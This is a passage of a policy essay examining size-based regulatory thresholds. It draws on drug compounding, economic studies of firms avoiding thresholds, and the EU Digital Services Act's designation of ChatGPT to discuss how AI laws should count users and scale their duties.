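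On safety, the industry's trade group, the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, argues that people blame compounding for the faults of illegal sellers. Its *Kudos to FDA!?* praises the FDA for separating counterfeit and "research-grade" products from drugs that a licensed pharmacy makes on prescription. That distinction is fair, but inspectors have also found serious faults at established pharmacies. In a January 2026 letter to Boothwyn Pharmacy, the FDA (2026) said the company had distributed a tirzepatide injection that failed its sterility test and sold semaglutide whose strength differed from the label.

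Patients can make mistakes with a correctly made product too. Approved pens deliver a measured dose, while many compounded versions come in vials and patients fill their own syringes. The FDA warned in 2024 that some patients had injected 5 to 20 times the intended amount. By mid-2025, it had received more than 1,000 reports of adverse events linked to compounded semaglutide and tirzepatide.

Those reports don't give a rate of harm, because some of the events may have had other causes and many others surely went unreported. The true rate could be much higher or lower than the reports suggest. The FDA also can't compare the safety of 503A pharmacies with that of outsourcing facilities, because only the facilities have to report injuries and production. Congress exempted pharmacies from both requirements, which removed much of the evidence it would need to judge whether the lighter rules are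 safe.

Many patients don't know about the extra risk, so they can't knowingly accept it as users of an experimental chatbot might. Pitts cites a study of 79 websites that sold compounded GLP-1 drugs. Fewer than half disclosed that the products lacked FDA approval, and more than a third stated or implied that the products were approved. In a survey by the National Consumers League, 71% of the women questioned believed that sellers had to test these drugs and prove them safe before selling them.

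The crackdown hasn't ended the business. *A “New Era” of Consumer Medicine?* (JD Supra) reports that Makary had spoken of seeing the end of unlawful mass compounding in 2026, but questions whether sections 503A and 503B are enough to achieve that. In November, *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) still described telehealth companies with lucrative businesses in compounded weight-loss drugs.

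### What carries over to AI

Writers who compare AI with drugs usually have full drug approval in mind. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, argued that complex algorithms resemble drugs because even experts may not know exactly how they work, and proposed a federal agency that could require approval before the riskiest ones go on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, is more cautious. It points out that regulators would struggle to define the product, that nobody knows the range of possible harms well enough to design a trial around it, and that several companies may share responsibility for one system. Drug compounding is a better comparison for scaled duties because it shows what happens when a law has lighter rules for small producers.

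The vitamin problem could easily arise in AI. Suppose a law exempts assistants that a company builds for one client. A company could sell the same chatbot to 10,000 clients, put each client's name in its instructions and call every copy a custom product. An AI regulator could check for this by asking two of the "custom" chatbots the same 1,000 questions and comparing the answers, which costs far less than the FDA's work of inspecting a pharmacy and reading its prescriptions. But the regulator would need a legal right of access to the chatbots and a rule about how different their answers must be to count as custom.

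Human review, like a doctor's prescription, can become a formality. A hiring company may promise that a recruiter makes every decision, then give the recruiter a ranked list with the "reject" boxes already ticked. If a law exempts tools that leave the decision to a person, the regulator should check how often recruiters overrule the tool and how long they spend on each application, because a contract clause is weak evidence that a person really decides.

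Section 503B also shows the danger of letting companies choose their own category. A company will normally enter the stricter one only if it gains something, such as hospital customers. If an AI law offers a voluntary "large provider" status, the companies that sign up may be those whose customers demand it, and a company with 150 million users could stay out. The law should assign the category based on a number that companies must report. This would be easier for AI than for drugs, since a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually count its active accounts automatically. Even very small companies could report that number once a year.

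Responsibility for a compounded drug is split among the telehealth company that advertises it, the doctor who prescribes it and the pharmacy that makes it. States license the doctor and the pharmacy, while the FDA polices the advertising claims and the copying rule. Responsibility for AI products is similarly split. One company trains the model, another builds an app on it and a landlord uses the app to reject a tenant. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems built on them. The Massachusetts board and the FDA each had part of the evidence about the New England Compounding Center. An AI Office that receives test results but not complaints could miss a problem for the same reason.

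### Where the comparison breaks down

A pharmacy needs ingredients, clean rooms and trained staff before it can double its output, whereas an AI company can rent the extra computing power it needs within minutes. A small AI provider can therefore become a large one before a regulator has processed its paperwork.

This affects where to put a threshold. Suppose a test takes T weeks to arrange and complete, and the number of users doubles every D weeks. To have the result by the time the company reaches N* users, the duty must begin at

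N* / 2^(T/D) users.

The chatbot test in the earlier example breaks even at 200,000 users. If the test takes 12 weeks and the number of users doubles every four weeks, the duty has to begin at 25,000 users. If the number doubles every week, the duty has to begin at 49 users, which is hardly different from testing before release. A legislator can't know the growth rate in advance, but the law could instead forbid a company to accept more than 200,000 users until its chatbot has passed the test. The company could enforce that limit on its own sign-up page.

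Copies of software are also identical, unlike batches of a drug. A pharmacy can make a thousand clean batches and then a contaminated one, so inspectors have to keep returning. A regulator who tests a chatbot once learns something about every copy in use, at least until the company changes it. If the test misses a fault, though, all the users are exposed to it at once. A company that runs its own chatbot can correct a wrong dose in its answers for everyone in an afternoon, whereas nobody can recall a drug that a patient has already injected. An open-weight model is closer to the drug, because its developer can't recall the copies.

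Many small AI products share one underlying model, and testing that model protects the users of all of them. Similarly, many compounding pharmacies can buy semaglutide from the same factory. But the FDA doesn't review the quality of bulk ingredients for compounding before pharmacies use them, or assess the factories in advance. In early 2026, it announced a plan to limit compounders' access to GLP-1 ingredients, according to Close Concerns. Acting on a few suppliers instead of thousands of pharmacies makes sense, and it is easier still in AI, where a handful of developers supply most of the leading models. But a pharmacy can still contaminate a clean ingredient, and app developers should likewise remain responsible for what they add to a model.

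The reward for avoiding the stricter rules is probably also smaller in AI. A company that sells a copied drug under section 503A avoids clinical trials that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and may take sales from a product priced at $1,000 a month. The Future Society estimated the cost of an AI evaluation at about €1.4 million. If the stricter duties cost large AI companies only that much, they have less to gain from posing as small ones, especially when they already do most of the work. The history of compounding is therefore stronger evidence against a very wide gap between light and heavy duties than against having two levels at all.

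## How firms respond to size thresholds

When a duty begins at a fixed number of users, a company just below that number can lose money by growing. Economists have studied the same problem in tax, labour and environmental law, where thousands of firms operate close to a threshold. How a firm avoids the duty matters for safety, because turning users away exposes fewer people to harm, while hiding them exposes just as many and gives the regulator a false count.

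### Why a company stops short

Suppose the law requires the $2 million chatbot test only from companies with more than 200,000 users, and a company earns $20 a year per user before paying for the test. With exactly 200,000 users, it earns $4 million. One more user would add $20 but require the company to pay for the test, reducing its profit to about $2 million. It would need 300,000 users to earn $4 million again. If it expects to reach between 200,000 and 300,000 users, it makes more money by stopping at 200,000.

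Growth is unprofitable over a range of F / m users, where F is the cost of the duty and m is the profit per user. A company that earned $2 per user would have to grow from 200,000 users to 1.2 million before the growth paid off.

A company that could reach 250,000 users has other options. The last column is again based on the assumption that the test prevents $10 of harm per user.

| Choice | Actual users | Yearly profit | Expected harm to users |
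|---|---|---|---|
| Grow and take the test | 250,000 | $3 million | None |
| Stop at the threshold | 200,000 | $4 million | $2 million |
| Grow, but report 200,000 users | 250,000 | $5 million, minus any penalty | $2.5 million |
| Split into two companies of 125,000 | 250,000 | $5 million, minus the cost of splitting | $2.5 million |

At 250,000 users, the test benefits society more than it costs, but it is the company's least profitable choice unless penalties or the cost of splitting are high.

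### How economists measure avoidance

*Bunching* is an excess of firms just below a threshold, compared with the number expected if the threshold did not exist. To measure it, economists sort firms into narrow bins by size and count the firms in each. They fit a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold and extend it across the gap, which gives the expected number near the threshold. The usual measure is

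b = (actual firms − expected firms) / expected firms per bin,

counted over the bins just below the threshold. If the curve predicts 1,000 firms in each of ten bins and the actual total is 13,000, then b is 3.

Bunching estimates assume that firm sizes would vary smoothly without the threshold, which isn't quite true. Firms tend to report round numbers, so they can cluster at a round-number threshold even when they aren't avoiding the rule. Comparing the years before and after the rule began helps separate the two effects. The method also needs many firms. In Asatryan and Peichl (2016), *Responses of Firms to Tax, Administrative and Accounting Rules*, one Armenian threshold was hard to study partly because only 250 to 300 firms were in the group above it. A threshold of 45 million users would affect so few AI companies that nobody could measure bunching there.

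### Firms that produce less

The best evidence that firms really produce less comes from very small Finnish businesses. Until 2016, a firm with less than €8,500 in annual sales did not have to charge or report value-added tax (VAT). Using tax records for 2000 to 2013 and bins of €100, Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2016) found a b of 3.0 in *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms*.

Harju and colleagues used two reforms to separate the effect of the tax from that of the paperwork. In 2004, Finland cut the tax for firms just above the threshold. A firm with €10,000 in sales and no deductible expenses owed €250 instead of €2,200, but bunching (b) barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.4. In 2010, Finland let small firms file one VAT report a year instead of twelve and claim the tax reduction by ticking a box. Bunching then fell to 2.1. Firms that had registered voluntarily, and so did the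 paperwork whatever their sales, did not bunch. The estimated cost of VAT reporting for a small firm, including the effort of understanding the rules, was about €1,600 a year, almost a fifth of sales at the threshold.

Hiding sales would probably have left firms just below the threshold with unusually large wage bills and equity for their reported sales, but the data show no such pattern. The evidence can't rule out cash work that left no trace. Almost 25% of the firms just below the threshold were in the same €1,000 band a year later, compared with about 10% in nearby bands.

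About 90% of the firms near the threshold had a single owner. A hairdresser can easily stop taking bookings in November, but an AI startup whose investors expect rapid growth would probably find it much harder to stop at 200,000 users. The lesson about paperwork is more likely to apply to AI companies, so a simpler form may do more than a lower fee to stop them from avoiding a duty.

A threshold can also affect firms far above it, because a firm that holds back this year starts next year from a smaller base. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, show this with a simple model. Suppose a share q of small firms become large each year and a share h of large firms become small. The share of firms that are large settles at

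q / (q + h).

If a threshold deters a fraction p of the firms that would have grown, the share settles at

(1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + h).

When q and h are both 10%, half of all firms are large. If the threshold deters one in five growing firms, that share falls to 44%.

A fuller version of the model estimates the effects of a Finnish payroll tax that was about 2.5 percentage points higher for firms with more than €50,500 in annual capital depreciation. The threshold reduced the number of firms above it by 18%, and the shortfall extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold. Employment, capital and value added at the affected firms were about 10% lower. A bunching study would have missed most of this because it covers only firms near the threshold. But the tax took a share of payroll every year for decades, so a one-off safety test should have a much smaller effect.

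### Firms that report less

French labour law was long a standard example of rules that lead firms to stay small. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council, share profits with staff and take on several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The main sign of avoidance was that far more firms declared 49 employees than 50.

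Those numbers came from the firms' own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce*, rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, which are hard to falsify because they list every employee and errors bring heavy fines. The spike at 49 disappeared in the rebuilt counts. At every size, most firms had declared the wrong headcount, but the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 or 51 employees tended to declare 49.

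An employer risks little by under-reporting its headcount on the tax return. The figure doesn't affect the firm's taxes, so inspectors have no reason to check it. But it is usually the only figure that unions and employees can look up. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% once the *declared* headcount passed 49. A firm with 55 employees could therefore declare 49 and quite possibly never face a demand for a council.

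The related working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), finds that the threshold may have only limited effects on firms' performance and growth. With the correction, the economy probably loses less than earlier studies suggested, but employees at firms that under-report their size lose protections that the law already gives them.

Asatryan and Peichl used tax audits to estimate how much of firms' bunching below a size threshold came from false reporting. Armenian firms with gross income below 100 million drams, about $240,000, could use simplified accounts instead of international standards and file taxes quarterly instead of monthly. Firms bunched below this threshold, mainly because of the accounting rules. When the researchers added the income that auditors had uncovered and measured the bunching again, the change implied that under-reporting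 explained about 60% of it. This estimate assumes that auditors found all the unreported income, so the true share could be higher, and under stronger assumptions it approaches 100%. The tax authority didn't choose firms to audit at random, which makes the estimate less certain, but audits were no more common near the threshold.

The same firms did not bunch at Armenia's VAT threshold of about $140,000. Asatryan and Peichl suggest that firms of that size can handle the paperwork, unlike a Finnish business with €8,500 in sales. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Harju and colleagues cite evidence that British firms bunch at a VAT threshold of about €100,000.

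An AI law that relies on companies' own user counts could have the same problem as France's size thresholds. Online services already dispute how to count their users, and an AI regulator has nothing like payroll records to check those counts against unless the law gives it access to the company's logs or bills for computing power.

### Firms that avoid an audit

A law could give every company the same duties and have the regulator check large ones more closely, but companies would still have a reason to look small. DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025), in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, studied US corporations near $10 million in assets. In the 2004 tax year, corporations above that threshold began having to file a detailed new form comparing their accounts with their tax return. They were also audited more often than smaller corporations,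 and the gap in audit rates widened from 7.5 percentage points in 2002–2003 to 13.7 in 2004–2005. Corporations hadn't bunched just below the threshold before these changes, but afterward those near it cut their reported assets by about $500,000, or 5%.

Firms were evidently avoiding the audits rather than the form. S corporations, a comparison group whose shareholders pay the tax on their profits, had to file the same form from 2006 but rarely faced an audit at any size, and they did not bunch in 2006 or 2007. The main group stopped bunching in 2009–2010, when the gap in audit rates had become small, even though the form was still compulsory.

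Firms could have wanted to stay below the threshold even if they weren't cheating. DeBacker and colleagues estimated the staff time for an audit at about $6,700 and the average extra tax at about $50,000. They found no sign that firms just below the threshold paid unusually low tax rates. The tax returns don't show whether firms held fewer assets or only reported fewer.

The evidence of misreporting is clearer for Spanish firms. *Size-Dependent Policies and Firm Behavior* (Almunia Candela, 2013) includes work with David Lopez-Rodriguez showing that firms cut their reported revenue by up to 7.5% to stay below €6 million, the level above which a special unit audited firms more often. Their reported costs for materials and labour followed the pattern expected of tax evasion rather than lower production. An AI regulator that reads test results only from companies with many users should expect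 some companies to understate their user numbers, especially those with poor results.

### Firms that split or start small

Firms can also split a business into parts that are each exempt. Harju and colleagues cite a study of large Japanese firms that split into smaller ones when Japan introduced a VAT threshold. A firm that hasn't opened yet can qualify for an exemption more cheaply by choosing an exempt size from the start.

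Some US hog farms stayed small to avoid regulation after 2003, when the government tightened its water pollution rules for farms with more than about 2,500 hogs. A hog produces roughly 1.4 gallons of manure a day (*Going Half Hog*, Chicago Policy Review, 2012), so potential pollution grows with the herd much as expected injuries grow with a chatbot's users. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) compares farm censuses from 2002 and 2007. The number of farms dropped sharply at the threshold in 2007 but not in 2002. An estimated 8% of the farms near the threshold that the rules might have covered stayed just below it, and up to 23% did in some states. Sneeringer and Key's academic paper, *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), finds that most of the avoidance came from new farms that opened just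 below the threshold.

*Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) matched Iowa's farm records to water monitors downstream. Ammonia fell by 6–8% downstream of the large farms that the rules covered, but pollution rose downstream of exempt mid-sized farms. The study found no overall effect on water quality distinguishable from zero. In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), Chen explains that growth in the number of mid-sized farms offset the gains from regulating large ones. This matches Kaplow's theoretical warning that an exemption moves harmful business to exempt firms.

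There was more avoidance in California's carbon market, but it did much less damage. The market exempts sites that emit less than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. In *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, Oumarou (2024) compared emissions in 2011, before the market began, with those in 2013. By 2013, a cluster of sites had appeared just below the threshold, but it disappeared when Oumarou excluded sites that were new since 2011. The share of firms below the threshold rose by more than 10 percentage points in 2012. On average, exempt firms made up about 40% of all firms but produced only about 1% of emissions, so regulating them would have added many firms to the market while covering few additional emissions.

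A legislator setting an AI threshold therefore needs to know how much of the total harm comes from companies below it, and how easily other companies could get below it. AI companies could do so easily. One that plans a chatbot for 250,000 people could instead launch two brands on the same model, each with 125,000 users, at far less cost than building a second hog farm. Legislators can prevent this by adding together the users of all products under common ownership.

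### Why some thresholds produce little bunching

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. One of its costliest duties is to have an outside auditor vouch for a company's internal financial controls. This duty applies to companies with a public float of at least $75 million, meaning the market value of shares that insiders don't hold. In *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, Dharmapala (2023) collected public floats from company filings for 1993 to 2015. Companies did not bunch below the threshold before the Act, but afterwards there were 151 more observations just below it than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13%. Almost all of the excess came from 2003 to 2009. It had virtually disappeared by 2010–2015, even though Congress made the exemption for companies below the threshold permanent in 2010.

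Dharmapala concludes that claims of a heavy burden are doubtful, but also explains why the evidence from bunching is inconclusive. A company compares the cost of the duty with the cost of staying below the threshold. To hold down its public float, it might get insiders to buy shares, or it might publish bad news to lower the share price. If that would cost $500,000 and compliance costs $400,000, the company complies, so there is no bunching even though the duty is expensive. The duty may also benefit the company, for example by reassuring investors, which would offset part of a high cost. Still, earlier accounting research suggests that companies can manage their public float without enormous expense.

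By contrast, Ewens, Xiao and Xu report significant bunching at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, where different disclosure and audit rules begin, in their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*. They estimate that the rules at $75 million cost a company on the margin $122,000 a year, or 1.3% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Their cost estimates are 10–70% below those from earlier studies and surveys, which narrows the disagreement. The three also find that some companies respond by never going public, which counts of companies near a threshold would miss. In their model, removing all the regulatory costs they measured would raise the average likelihood that a venture-backed company goes public from 2.47% to 3.72%.

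An AI company can control its user count more easily than its share price, since it can close its sign-up page. But it has little reason to close the page if the threshold is high and the duty is cheap. Suppose the €1.4 million evaluation that The Future Society priced began at 45 million users, and a company earned €20 per user. The unprofitable range would be 70,000 users, or about 0.16% of the threshold. Even at €1 per user, it would be only about 3%. The $2 million test at 200,000 users gives a company a far stronger reason to stop growing, because the unprofitable range is 100,000 users, or half the threshold.

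### Moving the threshold

Companies can also ask legislators to raise a threshold, which bunching studies treat as fixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter standards on US banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2015, Silicon Valley Bank had about $40 billion in assets, and its chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress to raise the threshold. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve relaxed many of those rules in 2019.

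Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Rising interest rates then cut the value of its bonds. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, appeared that April. It blamed the bank's managers first, and then supervisors who had been slow to see the problems and make the bank fix them. It also concluded that looser rules and less assertive supervision had made matters worse. The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could sell quickly. The review estimated that the bank would have fallen short of that requirement by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023, which would have given supervisors a clear breach to act on.

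Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, disputed that they were to blame. Michelle Bowman, another governor, called for an outside investigation because a single board member had overseen the review. The critics have a point about causes. Supervisors already had 31 open findings against the bank and failed to get the problems fixed, so another breach might not have changed much. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed falling interest rates, so it would probably have missed the bank's main weakness. Even if the bank had met the old liquidity requirement, it might not have survived withdrawals of $42 billion in a day. The higher threshold probably removed one useful warning, but there is no good evidence that the old threshold would have saved the bank.

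The banking case is better evidence about the politics of thresholds. A bank approaching a threshold had a strong reason to lobby against it, while depositors who might benefit from the stricter rules had little reason to notice. AI companies near a threshold and their investors would have the same incentive to lobby.

### Deciding that the law doesn't apply

New York City's law on automated hiring tools has no size threshold, but it leaves employers to judge whether its duties apply to them. Since July 2023, employers who use such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions.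 An employer can therefore claim that the law does not apply because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, much as drug compounders claimed that their copies were personalised medicines.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used a covered tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law. An employer whose audit found bias would also have a reason not to publish it, since doing so could invite a discrimination lawsuit, while the fines for a violation run from $500 to $1,500.

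A later audit suggests that some of the silence was non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The agency mostly waited for complaints and received only two in about two years. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, so few would know to complain.

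A threshold based on user numbers would give companies less room to argue that a law doesn't apply to them, because they can't interpret 250,000 users as 200,000. But it would still have the same weakness as New York's law if only companies that considered themselves covered had to report. If New York had required every employer to state which hiring tools it used and why it thought the law did not apply, the city could have checked the 373 employers for which the students found no audit.

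## AI laws that count users

Four laws that cover AI services use the number of users to trigger duties, with thresholds from 10,000 business customers to 45 million people a month. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the longest record. The EU adopted it in 2022 to regulate social networks, online shops and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier.

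### What the Digital Services Act requires above 45 million users

The DSA also imposes duties on services far below the threshold. Any company that stores content for its users must let people report illegal material and must give reasons when it removes something. Online platforms, which show that content to the public, must also handle complaints, label advertisements and protect children. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from most of the platform duties.

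The Digital Services Act's strictest tier begins at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A service in this tier is classed as a *very large online platform* or a *very large online search engine*. It must look for systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, public health or children's wellbeing, and take steps to reduce them. It must also pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data, keep a public archive of its advertisements and pay the Commission a yearly fee (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

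These duties may be expensive. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million, by the research arm of the technology trade association CCIA, to €260 million a year, by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. A cost of €260 million comes to €5.78 per user at 45 million users and €1.73 at 150 million. A company that earned €20 a year per user would have to grow from 45 million users to 58 million to cover that cost. Complying might cost much less for a chatbot near the threshold than for an established social network, but even at a tenth of the cost, the company would need another 1.3 million users to cover it. Companies therefore have more reason to dispute their counts under the DSA than they would if the threshold triggered only a €1.4 million evaluation.

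Amazon challenged the stricter tier itself, arguing among other things that it treated large companies unequally. According to Peers, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected that argument because larger companies present bigger risks. Amazon has appealed. The ruling supports the view that legislators may scale duties with use, but a court can uphold a threshold without deciding that 45 million is the best number or that smaller services should be exempt.

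Every platform and search engine must publish its average monthly number of EU users over the previous six months, and update the figure at least every six months. If the figure reaches 45 million, the Commission can designate the service, and the extra duties begin four months after it notifies the company. The Commission can also rely on other evidence, so a company can't avoid designation just by reporting a low number.

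A designated service leaves the tier only after a full year below the threshold. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult webcam site, on 27 May 2025, and the extra duties stopped four months later, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

### Why ChatGPT's duties arrived so late

OpenAI's published EU figures cover people who use ChatGPT to search the web. PYMNTS reports that a spokesperson confirmed the figures exclude all other uses.

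| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first figure, from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, was just below the threshold. The latest, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, equals about two-fifths of the EU's population.

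OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million monthly users on 22 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported. The Commission designated ChatGPT 313 days later. With four months allowed for compliance, the extra duties start a little more than 14 months after OpenAI reported that it was over the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027.

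The delay is longer when measured from the point at which use probably passed the threshold of 45 million users. The average for October 2024 to March 2025 was 41.3 million, but use was rising so quickly that the figure for March alone was probably above 45 million. There are 21 months between the end of that March and the end of 2026. Nearly seven passed before OpenAI published a figure above the threshold, the Commission took another ten to decide, and the last four are for compliance.

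Uncertainty about whether a chatbot is a search engine probably accounts for most of the time the Commission took to decide on ChatGPT. For the first group of services, companies had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated 19 services 67 days later, on 25 April, according to Lacourt (2023), in *DSA*. At the same speed, the Commission would have designated ChatGPT before the end of 2025, and the duties would have begun in April 2026. It had planned to decide by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026), but took five months longer.

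A lower threshold alone would not have solved the problem, because a product added to a popular chatbot can grow faster than the law's fastest procedure. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search at the end of October 2024. Even if the Commission had started the process that day and taken 67 days, the duties would have begun in May 2025, when the service had probably already passed 45 million users.

The delay matters less for some harms than for others. If a chatbot slightly distorts what people read about politics, an audit in 2027 can still help protect the next election, but 21 months would be far too long to wait for a harm that appears on the first day, such as wrong advice about a medicine. OpenAI did have some obligations in the meantime, since it had been subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation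 Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

Once designated, OpenAI must assess systemic risks every year and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical effect on them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The DSA therefore requires a check before release, but only for services with enough users to be designated. The firm notes that AI products change quickly and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on which changes count as critical.

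### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

The DSA, written before ChatGPT existed, defines an online search engine as an *intermediary service* (a go-between for other people's information) that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT with web access fits the definition. It writes an answer instead of listing links, but the definition allows any format. Some websites block it, but some also block Google, which indexes only a small share of the web's pages. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act also supports their argument, because it treats a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer as a possible search engine. They cite a figure that ChatGPT used its search function for 46% of queries.

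The argument is weakest on the requirement that a search engine be an intermediary service. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it looks less like an intermediary than a page of links does. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT stores what users type, as other search engines do, and is therefore a hosting service, which is a type of intermediary. They acknowledge that scholars still disagree about how to classify even ordinary search engines.

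They also argue that ChatGPT works like a search engine even when it doesn't search the web, because it answers from patterns it learned from much of the internet. This goes too far, because the definition covers a service that lets people search websites, and a model answering from its training isn't searching any websites. On their reading, an open-weight model running on a laptop with no internet connection might also count as a search engine.

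Joan Barata, a specialist in platform law, took the opposing view in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, saying that the label fits only part of ChatGPT because only some of its features are strictly search. Barata wanted the law to separate tools that help people search from tools that write elaborate answers, even when those answers start from a search.

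The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, but left open which of its uses the stricter duties cover. Citing a report by Politico, Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the duties should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when the same person then discusses whom to vote for.

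Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the DSA could cover ordinary conversations, because it requires a designated company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and the chat function could count as one. The Commission also announced that its new powers extend to any related system "where applicable". But it has limited earlier designations to part of a product. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, and WhatsApp for Channels, its public broadcasting feature.

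How the Commission reads "related systems" matters more for safety than the label does. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, or slowly comes to depend on it as a friend, may never trigger a web search. If the Commission reads the term narrowly, the duties triggered by ChatGPT's 185.6 million search users will leave out some of the chatbot's most serious harms. A law written for chatbots could avoid this by counting everyone who uses the product and applying the duties to the whole product.

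The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead, but Stan points out that this label brings *safe harbour*, which protects a company from liability for content that its users post. OpenAI might then have argued that ChatGPT's answers were third-party content. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are hosting services, OpenAI could try a similar argument under the search-engine label. Under either label, it would still have to explain why text written by its own model counts as third-party content.

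### When companies and regulators disagree about the count

The Commission warns in its list of designated services that the companies supplied the user numbers and that it hasn't necessarily accepted their methods. Some of the numbers are very close to the threshold. PPC Land reports that the list includes Roblox, a gaming service, with 46.6 million users and XNXX, an adult site, with exactly 45 million. Roblox would drop below the threshold if a new method counted 4% fewer users.

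Zalando, a German online fashion shop, had the largest gap between its own user count and the Commission's. It sells its own stock and lets other companies sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA, because a shop that describes its own goods isn't hosting anyone else's content. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the value of the other companies' sales.

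The General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that a person counts as a user if they were exposed to another seller's information, and that sales don't measure exposure because people look at many things they don't buy. For some products, Zalando showed the same page whoever the seller was, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing details such as a size. Zalando couldn't tell which of its 83 million users had seen other sellers' information, so the court allowed the Commission to count them all.

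This rule gives companies a reason to keep good records. If OpenAI couldn't tell search users from other users, the Commission could, by the same reasoning, count everyone in the EU who uses ChatGPT. The rule can also be harsh, because the court did not find that 45 million people had seen the other sellers' products. Zalando has appealed, arguing among other things that the court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

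Zalando also made the fair criticism to Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method leads to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law". A week after the Zalando ruling, the same court annulled the fees that the Commission had charged TikTok and Meta for 2023. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court held that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The Commission appealed.

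Telegram, a messaging app, reported 41 million EU users in February 2024. Six months later, it gave no number and said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The Commission began asking how Telegram counted. A lower figure could be honest, even though the wording looks evasive, because the DSA treats Telegram's public channels as a platform but not its private messages, so people who only message their friends don't count. Outsiders can't tell from the statement whether Telegram has 20 million relevant users or 44 million.

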